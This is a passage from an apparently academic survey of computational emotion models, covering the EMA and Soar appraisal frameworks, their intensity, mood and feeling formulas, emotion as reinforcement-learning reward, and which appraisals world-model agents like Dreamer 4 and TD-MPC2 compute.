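Everything EMA appraises depends on knowledge a designer supplied. For the pigeon scene, Marsella and Gratch specified eight facts that could be true or false, seven actions and the agent's preferences. They encoded the knowledge that running away avoids an attack and that an injury to the bird is bad. If they had left out the bird's welfare, the agent could not have responded to the bird's injury. The training exercise required about 40 actions and 50 facts, and its planner used a library of prewritten plans. Gratch and Marsella describe Dr Tom's utilities as "hard coded constants" and say that explaining where these values come from is outside the scope of their work.

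They reply that the appraisal rules don't depend on the subject matter. Clark Elliott's earlier Affective Reasoner needed a specific rule for each kind of event, for example that a goal in a football match is desirable if the agent supports the team that scored. EMA's rules refer only to general features, such as whether an action blocks something the agent values. The same rules can therefore apply to a cancer specialist and an actor with an umbrella. The designer still has to describe the situation, but the agent's planner can also use that description.

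Marsella and Gratch see this separation of knowledge from process as a strength, though they admit that the knowledge they supplied is only their best guess at what the actor was thinking. They suggest using formal methods to analyse how people understand a task, or studying situations with stricter rules. The separation addresses the complaint that EMA's emotions are scripted one at a time, but it doesn't explain how an agent could acquire its own goals and beliefs.

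Some other programs derive appraisals from Markov decision processes, which specify how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another and what reward follows. In 2004, Gratch and Marsella objected that these models could handle only a relatively small number of changes between situations, assumed fixed goals and were poorly suited to conversations about plans. The first objection is weaker now that a program can learn these changes by training a world model, without anyone listing them by hand.

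The emotion-focused coping strategies are harder to obtain this way. Training normally moves a predictor's estimates towards what happens, whereas wishful thinking moves an estimate away from the evidence because the outcome is undesirable. A trained agent might be too optimistic simply because it has seen too few failures. To show that it copes as Dr Tom does, an experimenter would have to make an outcome worse for the agent without changing the evidence about its probability, and find that the agent then judges that outcome less likely.

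## How appraisal guides behaviour and learning in Soar

In EMA, an agent uses appraisals mainly to cope with events. *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion* (Marinier, Laird and Lewis, 2009) makes the stronger claim that an agent needs appraisals to decide what to attend to and what to do next, even in a task as simple as pressing a button when a light comes on. Marinier, Laird and Lewis built their model in Soar, the architecture on which Marsella and Gratch had built EMA.

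A Soar agent keeps a description of its current situation, including its perceptions and goals, in working memory. It stores its knowledge of how to act as production rules. As *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains, each rule has conditions that test working memory and actions that change it. All matching rules fire in parallel. Some propose operators, which are candidate steps such as "attend to the light" or "move north", and others compare the proposals. Soar then selects one operator, applies it and repeats the cycle. When the agent does not know enough to choose or apply an operator, Soar declares an impasse and works on the problem separately. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a process called chunking can then turn the solution into a new rule.

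This machinery can run many different agents, so it doesn't determine how any particular agent should organise its behaviour. In 1990, the AI researcher Allen Newell proposed organising quick responses to the environment into eight operations: Perceive, Encode, Attend, Comprehend, Tasking, Intend, Decode and Motor, or PEACTIDM. But he didn't specify what information the operations use. For example, if three things happen at once, Attend has to pick one, and PEACTIDM doesn't specify how.

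Marinier and colleagues saw that appraisal theories specify the information but often don't explain why an agent would need it, other than to have an emotion. In the combined model, PEACTIDM's processes produce the appraisals, which provide the information that PEACTIDM needs.

### The cycle, step by step

The button task has two lights and two buttons, and the agent has to press the button that matches whichever light comes on.

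| Step | What happens in the button task | Appraisals produced |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Before the trial, the agent sets its goal and predicts that a light will come on | Outcome probability of this first prediction |
| Perceive | The agent receives the signal from the light | Suddenness, unpredictability |
| Encode | It records which light is on and that this allows progress | Goal relevance, intrinsic pleasantness |
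| Attend | It selects the light for further processing | None, but the choice uses the four appraisals from Perceive and Encode |
| Comprehend | It checks the light against its prediction | Conduciveness (whether the event helps or hinders the goal), discrepancy from expectation, control, power, and who or what caused the event and why |
| Intend | It chooses to press the button and predicts that the light will go off | Outcome probability of the new prediction |
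| Decode | It turns the choice into motor commands | None |
| Motor | It presses the button | None |

The simple task needs only some of these appraisals. The full model includes 11 of the 16 in Scherer's theory. Urgency is among the five it omits, which is notable because Simon's argument for interrupts began with urgent needs.

Before the agent attends to anything, each thing it perceives has its own partial appraisal frame. In the model's maze version, Attend makes a weighted random choice among these frames, favouring those with more extreme values. A sudden noise or something relevant to the goal is therefore more likely to get attention than a steady hum. Unlike an alarm, suddenness doesn't guarantee that the agent will deal with a stimulus. Only the selected frame becomes active and receives the remaining appraisals, whereas EMA completes many frames and then focuses on one.

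Predictions connect each cycle to the next. When the agent decides to press the button, it predicts that the light will go off and estimates how likely this is (the outcome probability). In the next cycle, Comprehend compares the prediction with what happened, and the mismatch is the discrepancy from expectation. If someone has disconnected the button, outcome probability and discrepancy are both high, which Marinier and colleagues expect to produce surprise. After a few failed presses, a person would lower the estimate and might feel ashamed of having broken the button or angry at the experimenter for disabling it.

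The flow of information also fixes part of the order of the appraisals. The agent can't judge the discrepancy until it has compared the event with a prediction. Marinier and colleagues' model therefore falls between Scherer's fixed sequence and Marsella and Gratch's variable one.

Marinier and colleagues call appraisals a by-product of the system's normal operation because the agent produces them in the course of ordinary control. They come close to Sloman's view that emotional states arise from mechanisms an agent needs anyway, but go further by calling appraisals "a functionally required part of cognitive processing". Attend certainly needs some way to rank stimuli, but it could use a single score, as the nursemaid's filter does with insistence, without calculating suddenness or pleasantness separately. The argument shows that control needs information of this general kind, but not that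 it needs the particular appraisals on Scherer's list.

### How strong is the emotion?

A frame contains several values, but the agent also needs one number for how much an emotion should influence its behaviour. Marinier and colleagues calculate this intensity by multiplying a surprise factor by an average of the other numerical appraisals:

$$I = \big[(1-OP)(1-DE) + OP \cdot DE\big] \times \frac{S + UP + \frac{|IP|}{2} + GR + \frac{|Cond|}{2} + \frac{|Ctrl|}{2} + \frac{|P|}{2}}{n}$$

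Here $OP$ is outcome probability, $DE$ is discrepancy from expectation, $S$ is suddenness, $UP$ is unpredictability, $IP$ is intrinsic pleasantness, $GR$ is goal relevance, $Cond$ is conduciveness, $Ctrl$ is control and $P$ is power. $n$ is how many of the seven appraisals in the average have values. Pleasantness, conduciveness, control and power run from −1 to 1, and the others from 0 to 1. The formula ignores minus signs because failing an exam can be as intense as passing one.

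Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the light will go off, but it stays on. The discrepancy is 1, so the surprise factor is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If suddenness is 0.4, goal relevance is 0.8 and conduciveness is −0.8, the average is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.53. The intensity is 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.48, and the emotion is negative because conduciveness is negative. If the light had gone off as predicted, with a conduciveness of 0.8, the surprise factor would have been 0.1 and the intensity 0.05.

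The paper's example doesn't quite fit the printed formula. When the light first comes on, suddenness, goal relevance, conduciveness and outcome probability are all 1. There is no discrepancy value yet, so the model uses outcome probability alone as the surprise factor. The formula gives 1 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83, but Marinier and colleagues report an intensity of 1, which is the result if conduciveness contributes 1 instead of 0.5.

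The surprise factor is the main difference from EMA, where an outcome causes the most intense emotion when it is certain. Marinier and colleagues wanted expected events to cause weaker emotions than unexpected ones, but their formula gives a perfectly predicted event an emotional intensity of zero, no matter how bad the event is. Under this formula, someone who was certain of losing their job would feel nothing when they lost it. Marinier and colleagues had criticised EMA's multiplication because a single zero makes the whole product zero, but their surprise factor can have the same effect.

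### Emotion, mood and feeling

The model distinguishes emotion, mood and feeling. Emotion is the currently active frame. Mood is a frame that builds up from past emotions. Feeling combines the two and is what the agent perceives in its working memory. The distinction between emotion and feeling comes from Damasio, for whom an emotion changes the body and a feeling is the perception of that change. Marinier and Laird's earlier framework, Soar-Emote, described in *Toward a Comprehensive Computational Model of Emotions and Feelings*, included bodily influences. The 2009 model has almost no physiology, so its agent perceives only a set of appraisal values.

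Mood starts at zero on every appraisal. At each step it moves 10% of the way towards the current emotion and then decays by 1%:

$$m_{t+1} = 0.99\,\big[m_t + 0.1\,(e_t - m_t)\big]$$

In this equation, $m$ is the mood's value on one appraisal, such as conduciveness, and $e$ is the emotion's value on the same appraisal. If the mood is 0.5 and an event produces an emotion of −1, the mood drops to about 0.35. A good mood is therefore still positive after one setback, but several in a row turn it bad. With no emotion acting on it, a mood would lose half its strength in about 69 steps. In EMA, a mood disappears as soon as the appraisals it is based on do.

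Soar's designers assume that people take roughly 50 milliseconds per step. At that pace, 69 steps take about 3.5 seconds, far less time than a human mood lasts. Marinier and colleagues chose the percentages for their experiments and warned against comparing the maze agent's timing with a person's.

To produce a feeling, the model combines mood and emotion separately for each appraisal:

$$C = 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(S)\,\log_b(|S| + 1), \qquad S = \sum_{v} \mathrm{sgn}(v)\,\big(b^{10|v|} - 1\big)$$

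The sum covers the mood value and the emotion value. ($S$ here is not the suddenness in the intensity formula.) The base $b$ is about 2.718 when the two values have the same sign and 1.1 when they have opposite signs. The model limits the result to between −1 and 1. Two small values with the same sign nearly add, while two large ones give a result close to the larger.

Suppose an event has a conduciveness of −0.8. In a neutral mood, the feeling is also −0.8. A good mood of 0.5 reduces it to −0.45, but a bad mood of −0.5 leaves it at about −0.8. A bad mood therefore intensifies the feeling from a serious setback much less than a good mood softens it. Mood makes more difference to small setbacks. For example, a mood of −0.2 turns an emotion of −0.2 into a feeling of −0.26.

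The model combines individual appraisals rather than whole emotions, so the result can be unexpected. In an example from Marinier and colleagues, an emotion of joy and an anxious mood combine to produce a feeling closest to disgust. They suggest that something similar might explain why people are sometimes confused about their feelings, but had not tested this.

### Buttons and mazes

In the button demonstration, the agent briefly feels joy when the light comes on. The feeling disappears as soon as the agent confirms that it expected the light. The same happens when it presses the button and the light goes off. In a second version, the light stays on, so the agent feels displeasure. The displeasure continues after the agent compares the result with its prediction, because the prediction was wrong.

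The second demonstration used Eaters, a simple grid world similar to Pac-Man. The agent has to reach a goal square but can see only the four squares next to its own. It estimates its distance from the goal without allowing for walls. When it meets a wall to the east with the goal beyond, it is most likely to attend to the wall, because the wall is relevant to the goal, unexpected and unpleasant. The agent finds that it can't go that way and ignores the wall. It then considers the other directions and ignores them too, because each leads away from the goal.

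With no options left, the agent turns to Tasking and creates a subtask of getting one column further east, in any row. Going north no longer counts as a step backwards, so it can move around the wall. While working on a subtask, the agent is less confident and gives its next prediction only a moderate probability. It also checks whether it is closer to the goal than when it began any earlier subtask. If it isn't, it appraises its situation as less conducive.

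Feeling directly affects one decision, which is whether to give up during a subtask. The agent may give up if its feeling of conduciveness is negative. It chooses between giving up and attending to the remaining directions, and the weight on giving up grows exponentially with the intensity of the feeling. A recent run of progress makes the agent more persistent because the resulting good mood weakens the negative feeling.

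Marinier and colleagues ran the agent 1,000 times in each of five mazes. Four had a 44-move route to the goal, and the fifth had no route. The first two required no subtasks, so the agent could never give up. It took longer to finish the second because it kept attending to the walls that lined the path. It sometimes gave up in the third and fourth mazes, which required one and four subtasks respectively, and always gave up in the fifth. It abandoned the fifth slightly sooner than the fourth because it detected that its later subtasks weren't bringing it closer to the goal.

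The agent's positive feelings lasted longer than its negative ones when it succeeded, about as long when it failed in the third or fourth maze, and for less time in the impossible maze. To count feelings, Marinier and colleagues labelled each one with the closest emotion in Scherer's theory, but the agent never used these labels.

These results show that the parts work together and that feeling can help an agent abandon a hopeless task, but not that feeling does this better than a simpler method. Marinier and colleagues compared different mazes rather than agents with and without feelings, and they acknowledge that an agent could give up without any emotion. A counter that made giving up more likely after each unproductive subtask might work as well. The agent also abandoned some mazes it could have solved. Feeling almost certainly has a causal role here, but only because the designers wrote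 the rule that connects it to giving up.

### Feeling as a reward

The maze agent never improves with practice, but Soar can also learn which operators to prefer. Nason and Laird introduced the mechanism for this in *Soar-RL* so that an agent could use statistics about the past success of its actions. The manual chapter on Soar's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the mechanism as tuning the agent's operator selection to a given reward function, which someone still has to supply.

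Marinier's 2008 thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, explored emotion as the source of reward. Marinier called it an "intrinsic motivator" because the reward comes from the agent's own evaluation of events rather than directly from the environment. He and Laird also published the idea that year in *Emotion-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. Their learning model allowed actions to fail, while the 2009 maze agent never tried to walk through a wall.

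Suppose the reward is the intensity of the feeling, with a minus sign when conduciveness is negative. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent updates its estimate of an operator's value like this:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\big]$$

Here $Q(s,o)$ is the estimated value of operator $o$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ and $o'$ are the next situation and operator, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each experience moves the estimate. In an example with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent values going north at 0.2, goes north and meets a wall, where its best option is worth 0.3. If the agent is rewarded only at the goal, $r$ is 0 and the estimate rises to 0.207. If the reward is instead a feeling of −0.4, the estimate falls to 0.167, so the agent learns from the wall before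 it reaches the goal.

This could speed up learning considerably in a maze where the goal is 44 moves away. But much of the benefit might come from the distance estimate the designer built into the appraisals. A reward for getting closer to the goal would supply the same information without emotion, so an experiment would need to include an agent with that reward for comparison to show what feeling adds.

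Mood complicates the method further. It can extend a reward over steps when little happens, so an agent making steady progress keeps receiving a positive signal. But with mood, the same move in the same square can earn different rewards depending on what happened earlier. The learning rule can't account for the difference unless the agent's description of its situation includes its mood.

The surprise factor causes another difficulty. If the agent learned to predict its success perfectly, the intensity of its emotion on reaching the goal would fall to zero, and without a lasting mood, the reward would too. The emotion would help the agent learn a task but give it little reason to keep doing the task well. The 2009 maze agent avoids this only because it doesn't learn to predict. It always expects an open path towards the goal, however many walls it has met.

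Marinier's thesis also extended the model to automatically set the learning rate and the exploration rate, which is how often the agent tries something other than the option it currently considers best. If feeling controls these settings, it is closer to a global control state than when it serves as a reward, because it changes how the agent learns and chooses in every situation.

### What the designers supplied

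In the work described so far, the agent learns which operators to select. Its designers supplied almost everything that produces its feelings: the appraisals, the rules that calculate them, and the formulas for intensity, mood and feeling. They also set values for the particular world. For example, they built the Eaters agent to dislike walls, expect few of them, and attribute every event to nature and chance. Marinier and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they had not yet explored how an agent might learn its appraisal values.

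Work on Soar showed that some appraisals can come from processes an agent needs for other reasons. An agent that makes predictions and checks them has most of what it needs to calculate discrepancy. Mood and feeling, however, depend on dedicated mechanisms. One rule moves mood 10% of the way towards each emotion, and a formula combines mood with emotion to produce feeling. These are additions because nothing in PEACTIDM requires the agent to keep a running average of its appraisals.

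### Emotion in Soar since 2009

It is unclear whether the current release of Soar still includes the appraisal mechanism. Marinier and colleagues' diagram of Soar 9 includes an appraisal detector, which turns the active frame into the current emotion. *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) also lists emotion among its keywords. Soar still includes reinforcement learning, which accepts any reward function a designer gives it, so a designer could still use a feeling as the reward.

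*A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) describes how to add emotion to the Common Model, a summary of what researchers agree a humanlike mind must contain, which does not yet include it. In the proposal, one module monitors the rest of the system and produces simple appraisals such as surprise and familiarity. An emotion module combines these with signals from the body and the senses, and with more complex appraisals from ordinary reasoning. The resulting values, such as how pleasant and how aroused the state is, can change how memory, perception and action work. The proposal cites Marinier and Laird's use of emotion as reward as one simple example of such an effect. Rosenbloom and his colleagues consulted participants in a 2022 workshop that had produced an earlier version, but could not reach a consensus even within that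 group.

*Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) argues that Soar doesn't need a module to create emotions. When Soar reaches an impasse, it stops its normal processing, searches for a new action, and stores what it found as a rule. The paper links stages of this process to surprise, nervousness and relief, and concludes that Soar would have emotions if it could recognise these patterns in its own operations. One of the patterns is still hypothetical, because Soar doesn't yet increase parallel processing when it has less time to find an action. The paper also requires an agent to recognise such a pattern in itself to have an emotion, whereas the 2009 agent can give up on a maze because of a negative feeling without recognising what kind of feeling it is.

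## Which appraisals a world-model agent already computes

Designers wrote the rules that produce appraisals in EMA and in the Soar agents. A world-model agent instead learns from data to predict what will happen and how much reward will follow. Predicting a loss of reward resembles judging an event undesirable, so training may already have given the agent some of the appraisals that those designers added by hand. Identifying them requires a list of the abilities an agent needs for appraisal.

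### Appraisal theory as a list of requirements

Gratch and Marsella, in *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems*, provide one. They argue that appraisal theory can serve as a "requirement specification" for anyone building a complex cognitive system. A system facing the same problems as people, they reason, has to support the same judgements and the same variety of responses. Their requirements are that:

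- the system can make most of the judgements in EMA's appraisal frames, such as desirability, likelihood, blame and control, and can tell whether an event is past, present or future
- the judgements can lead to any of EMA's kinds of coping, including those that change the agent's own goals or beliefs
- different components describe their situations in these same terms, so that one set of control rules works for all of them
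- components share their appraisals as a common measure of importance, for example to decide where the agent should look next

In one training exercise, a trainee playing an army captain has to persuade a simulated doctor in Iraq to move his clinic. The program appraises the negotiation in the same terms it uses for plans. If the outcome looks undesirable but avoidable, the doctor may change the subject. If that fails, the program may rate the situation as less controllable, and the doctor then starts bargaining as though any gain for the captain were a loss for himself.

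Gratch and Marsella also used the list to find gaps in AUSTIN, the architecture that controls these characters. An early version blamed people for actions that someone else had forced them to take. Gratch and Marsella observed that traditional cognitive systems plan well and reason well about desirability and likelihood, but that these systems rarely consider the social side of blame and tend to avoid responses such as denial.

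This standard is demanding because it comes from how people live with one another. An agent digging alone for diamonds has nobody to blame, so lacking that judgement may not harm it.

### How a world-model agent learns from imagined sequences

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft from the screen image, using a mouse and keyboard. A network called the tokenizer compresses each video frame into a set of numbers, the frame's latent representation. A second network, the dynamics model, uses these representations and the player's actions to predict the next frame's representation. Hafner and his colleagues trained both networks on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play.

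The dynamics model then receives the player's task, such as obtaining a particular item, as an input and gains two outputs. The reward head predicts the rewards, and the policy head predicts the player's next actions, so at this stage the agent imitates people.

To improve on imitation, the agent practises on sequences that its own model generates. Starting from a recorded scene, the policy head picks an action, the dynamics model produces the next latent representation, and the process repeats. The reward head scores each imagined step, while a new value head estimates the reward still to come. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual way of combining these estimates in the Dreamer family:

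$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat{r}_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the predicted reward, $z_{t+1}$ is the next imagined state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the rest of the imagined sequence and the value head's estimate for the next state. The value head learns to predict $V_t^{\lambda}$. The policy head learns to favour actions that turn out better than the value head estimated and to avoid those that turn out worse.

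Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of its hour-long test games and a diamond in 0.7%, without practising in the actual game. Its imagined futures were therefore accurate enough for it to learn something that applied to real ones.

### Imagining during training or while acting

Dreamer 4 uses imagination to improve its policy, and the policy head then chooses the actions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, state that the earlier DreamerV3 acts "without lookahead planning". *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this use of a model background planning. A decision-time planner consults its model while choosing an action.

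TD-MPC2 is a decision-time planner for controlling simulated bodies and robots. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, explain its procedure. At each step, it samples 512 candidate sequences of actions, imagines where each one leads and gives it a score:

$$\hat{J} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,\hat{r}_h + \gamma^H Q\big(z_H, \pi(z_H)\big)$$

The sum covers the predicted rewards over $H$ imagined steps. The last term is the estimated value of taking the policy's action $\pi(z_H)$ in the final imagined state $z_H$. The planner shifts its sampling towards the best-scoring sequences several times. The agent then takes only the first action and plans again, starting from the rest of the previous plan. The agent's successor, Newt, trains one such model on hundreds of tasks, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).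 The Sokoban network also plans while acting, but has no explicit world model.

TD-MPC2 has predictions and values available when it chooses an action. In Dreamer 4, imagined outcomes affect play only through what the policy learned from them earlier.

### Which requirements have a learned counterpart?

Researchers have long matched appraisals to quantities in reinforcement learning. The 2017 survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* treats appraisal variables as functions of an agent's history and its learned model. In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens suggests that a positive value estimate resembles hope, which anticipates a gain, and a negative one resembles fear, which anticipates a loss. He also reports that agents learning to walk along a slippery cliff simulate these emotions best when they use a model to predict whether their value estimates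 will prove too high or too low.

The table below also includes relevance and expectedness, which EMA records but Gratch and Marsella's list of requirements leaves out. Mappings marked "Reconstruction" are inferred from the agents' design, and none of these works proposes them.

| Requirement | Candidate in a world-model agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How much an outcome changes the value estimate | The 2017 survey derives relevance by planning with the model; using the change in value is a reconstruction |
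| Desirability | Predicted reward and value | Broekens, for value as hope or fear |
| Likelihood | Share of imagined sequences that contain the outcome | Reconstruction |
| Expectedness | Mismatch between the predicted and the observed state | Broekens, who derives novelty from the predicted likelihood of the next state |
| Past, present or future | Whether the agent observed the state or imagined it | Reconstruction |
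| Controllability | How far the best imagined action beats the average one | Reconstruction, close to one of two readings in Broekens |
| Changeability | Whether the outcome varies across imagined sequences in which the agent does nothing | Reconstruction |
| Credit and blame | None evident, beyond the effects of the agent's own actions | Broekens, on the lack of a concept of agency |
| Other viewpoints | None evident | Reconstruction |
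| Coping by acting or planning | Choosing actions, or learning to choose them, from imagined results | Reconstruction |
| Coping by changing goals or beliefs | None evident | Reconstruction |

Desirability has the best counterpart. Dreamer 4's value head takes the task into account, so the same scene can have one value when the task is to collect wood and another when it is to mine iron.

A value estimate is still less detailed than an EMA appraisal, because it adds together good and bad prospects that EMA would keep separate. DreamerV3 could preserve some of this detail, because its critic (the counterpart of the value head) predicts a distribution of possible total rewards. However, the agent learns from the average of that distribution, so opposite prospects can cancel out. A value estimate also covers only future reward. If an agent loses something it no longer needs for any reward, its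 value estimate need not fall, whereas EMA can represent distress about a past loss.

An observer usually has to extract the likelihood of an event from the world model. DreamerV3 directly outputs the probability that the current episode will continue, which in some games amounts to the probability of survival. For other outcomes, an observer could generate imagined sequences and count how many contain the outcome. If the agent falls into lava in 30 of 200 sequences, the estimated likelihood is 15%. The observer would need a way to recognise lava in the latent representations, because the model has no list of named events like the one EMA's designers provided.

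Blame is even harder to compute because Dreamer 4's dynamics model receives only the player's own mouse and keyboard inputs as actions, and predicts everything other creatures do as part of the scene. Comparing imagined sequences with different actions could show whether the agent caused some damage, but not whether another player meant to cause it or had a choice. Broekens notes that pride, shame and anger need a concept of agency that reinforcement-learning agents do not inherently have. A model trained on enough social behaviour might learn to represent people's intentions because this improves its predictions, but the agent would also have to use those representations to assign responsibility.

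An observer could imitate another viewpoint by giving Dreamer 4's value head a different task. The head would then estimate the scene's value for another goal, though still from the agent's own position. The agent does not compare the scene's value across goals on its own.

Dreamer 4's design also blocks the most direct route to wishful thinking, in which an agent's task biases its predictions, for example by making a danger disappear from them. The policy and reward heads can use everything the dynamics model represents, but the model makes its predictions without access to the task. The task can therefore influence an imagined future only through the actions the agent imagines taking. Hafner and his colleagues also excluded recordings selected for success when training these predictions, to avoid "optimistic generations". The value head might still overestimate future rewards.

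Dreamer 4 also cannot give up a goal when it fails, because a fixed sequence of prompts sets its tasks on the way to a diamond. These gaps in blame and coping are much the same as those Gratch and Marsella found in hand-built systems.

### A worked example of control

In this invented example, a warehouse robot is carrying a parcel down an aisle and estimates its future reward at 8. A forklift backs into the aisle. The robot's model now predicts a collision if the robot keeps going, which would reduce the estimate to 2. The model also predicts the results of four other actions.

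| Action | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Keep going | 2 |
| Speed up | 1 |
| Slow down | 2 |
| Turn left | 3 |
| Reverse | 7 |

The collision is undesirable, since it would cost 6 points of value, but reversing recovers all but 1 of them. One way to express the robot's control is the difference between its best action and the average of all five:

$$C = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_a Q(s,a) = 7 - 3 = 4$$

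If the robot had no reverse gear, its best option would be turning left, and the four remaining actions would average 2. Control would then be only 1, which fits the intuition that the robot is nearly helpless.

The average should weight all the actions equally, rather than by how often the robot takes them. Suppose a well-trained robot already reverses 90% of the time in this situation and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other actions. Weighting by these habits gives an average of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5, so the measure falls to 0.5. The robot would seem to have less control because it reliably does the right thing.

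Broekens discusses two other definitions, which he considers equally plausible. One subtracts the lowest value from the highest, which gives 6 here and represents freedom of choice. The other uses the difference in value between the present situation and the next to measure how complete the agent's learned knowledge is. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) instead calculates coping potential as the fraction of known threats that are outside the agent's view. If the robot knows of four threats and only the forklift is visible, its coping potential is 0.75, whether or not it can reverse. An observer can therefore find high, low or unchanged control in the same robot, depending on the formula.

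### Computing a quantity and using it

Any of these numbers could describe the robot without affecting what it does. To treat one as an appraisal in Gratch and Marsella's sense, we need evidence that the robot's response depends on it.

The value estimate meets this condition in TD-MPC2. If an experimenter clamped the value of every state after a collision at 9, the planner would tend to favour sequences that end in one. Goh and colleagues report a broader comparison, in which the policy chooses actions without the planner. The average score on a set of simulated movement tasks fell from 820 to 560, while the success rate on a set of robotic manipulation tasks fell only from 84% to 82%. Evaluating imagined futures therefore matters much more on some tasks than on others, although the comparison doesn't separate the contribution of the value estimate from that of the predictions.

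In Dreamer 4, the value head is a separate output that guides training. Deleting it after training should leave the agent's play unchanged, because the policy head doesn't read it. The policy may still respond to the signs of danger that the value head uses, since both heads read the same representation. Testing this would require changing those signs in the representation and checking whether the agent's actions change.

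Even during training, an agent may use only part of a quantity it computes. Dreamer 4's policy learns from whether an imagined result was better or worse than estimated, but not from by how much, so a slight disappointment counts the same as a disaster in that update. DreamerV3's policy also uses the size of the difference. An observer could therefore calculate the same emotional intensity in both agents, but it would directly influence policy learning only in DreamerV3.

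The control measure in the forklift example does worse, because a planner that takes the highest-valued action uses the action values but not the control an observer calculates from them. If reversing keeps its value of 7 and the other four actions each rise to 6.9, control drops from 4 to 0.08, but the planner still reverses. TD-MPC2 blends its best candidates, so the gaps between their values can affect its choice somewhat. Gratch and Marsella give control a much larger role, expecting it to help determine how the agent copes.

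In *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose affect is more closely tied to its decisions. They calculate affect from the distance to a goal and the expected utility of the best available action, without a separate emotion module. In one task, the agent walks along a corridor where each step has a 10% chance of dropping it into a trap. If it knows the risk, the part of its affect that reflects expected success rises from about 0.59 with five steps left to 0.9 with one, which looks like growing hope.

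But the agent has only one action in each state, so the hope can't change what it does. The simulation shows that affect can be calculated from quantities an agent would need to choose an action, but not whether the combined affect would ever guide a choice. The underlying theory also allows an agent to devalue its goal or reinterpret the situation, but these simulations model only acting.

Designers can deliberately connect appraisals to behaviour. For example, *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) feeds six hand-defined appraisals to the networks that choose actions and estimate value. But a network can learn to give an input almost no weight, so the connection alone doesn't prove that the agent uses the appraisals.

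To test whether a trained agent uses an appraisal of control, an experimenter would first find an internal signal that tracks control across many kinds of danger, not just forklifts. The experimenter would then change this signal while keeping the values of the available actions the same. If a low setting made the robot wait, look for other routes or give up the delivery, and a high setting made it persist, the signal would play the role that appraisal theory assigns to control.

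Imitation could also explain some of this behaviour. Dreamer 4 first learned to act by copying people, and its later training discourages it from straying far from what it copied. It might back away from a monster because human players did. Testing it on dangers absent from the recordings of human play, before and after its training in imagination, would help to separate copied caution from caution it learned by predicting harm.

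Broekens sees a use for emotion signals that have no effect on the agent. A robot that displays fear based on its own learning signals may be easier for people to understand, because they know what it is like to be afraid while learning. This is a good reason to show the robot's operator a falling value estimate, but displaying the estimate doesn't make it an appraisal, because the display plays no part in controlling the robot's behavior.

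### What an imagined danger changes

Sloman's secondary emotions require even more. An alarm has to respond to the imagined danger and disturb other processes, so an agent that merely rejects a dangerous route doesn't qualify.

During training, Dreamer 4 represents situations that don't exist. An imagined fall changes its policy, so the agent may later avoid a cliff it has never fallen from. When it meets the cliff in play, it responds to what it sees and has recently seen. That response is closer to a primary emotion, if it is an emotion at all, even though the agent learned it from imagined events.

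TD-MPC2 predicts dangerous outcomes while it is acting, but these predictions change its processing only slightly. It evaluates the same number of candidate action sequences whether the predicted outcomes are safe or disastrous. The planner gives a low score to a sequence that ends in a collision, discards it, and updates the plan from the highest-scoring sequences, so the worst predicted futures have the least influence on the plan. In people, by contrast, a frightening possibility often stays in mind even after they have decided to avoid it.

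In Goh and colleagues' version, Fast-TD-MPC, unfamiliar states change how the agent processes information. The agent normally uses a small network that imitates the planner. A gate measures how far the current latent state is from familiar ones and switches to the full planner when the distance passes a threshold. The planner also discards the plan left over from the last time it ran, because that plan is out of date. Under disturbances such as outside forces, this agent kept 95% of TD-MPC2's score on the movement tasks while taking about half as long per decision.

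The gate resembles an alarm, since a quick comparison switches the agent from habit to deliberation. But the designers built it in, and it reacts to unfamiliar states rather than predicted losses, so a familiar cliff edge might not trigger it and a harmless change in scenery could. It also starts deliberation, whereas a secondary emotion responds to what deliberation finds.

An experimenter could test for a learned secondary emotion by adding an imagined danger to a route that the agent was going to reject anyway. The best action would stay the same, so a planner that uses danger only to score its options should behave as before. If the agent instead planned for longer, turned its camera towards the source of the danger or became more cautious on unrelated tasks, the predicted danger would be affecting more than the route scores. The experimenter would then need to remove the internal signal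 of danger and check that these effects disappeared while the agent could still tell a safe route from a dangerous one.

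## Lasting global states, designed and learned

If a predicted collision made a robot more cautious for the next ten minutes, even in unrelated tasks, its state would resemble the emotion modes that Oatley and Johnson-Laird described, which change an agent's priorities and keep them changed. Designers have built such states in several ways. Experiments on simulated foragers and a language model offer some evidence about whether training can produce them too.

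### Shared settings in Psi and MicroPsi

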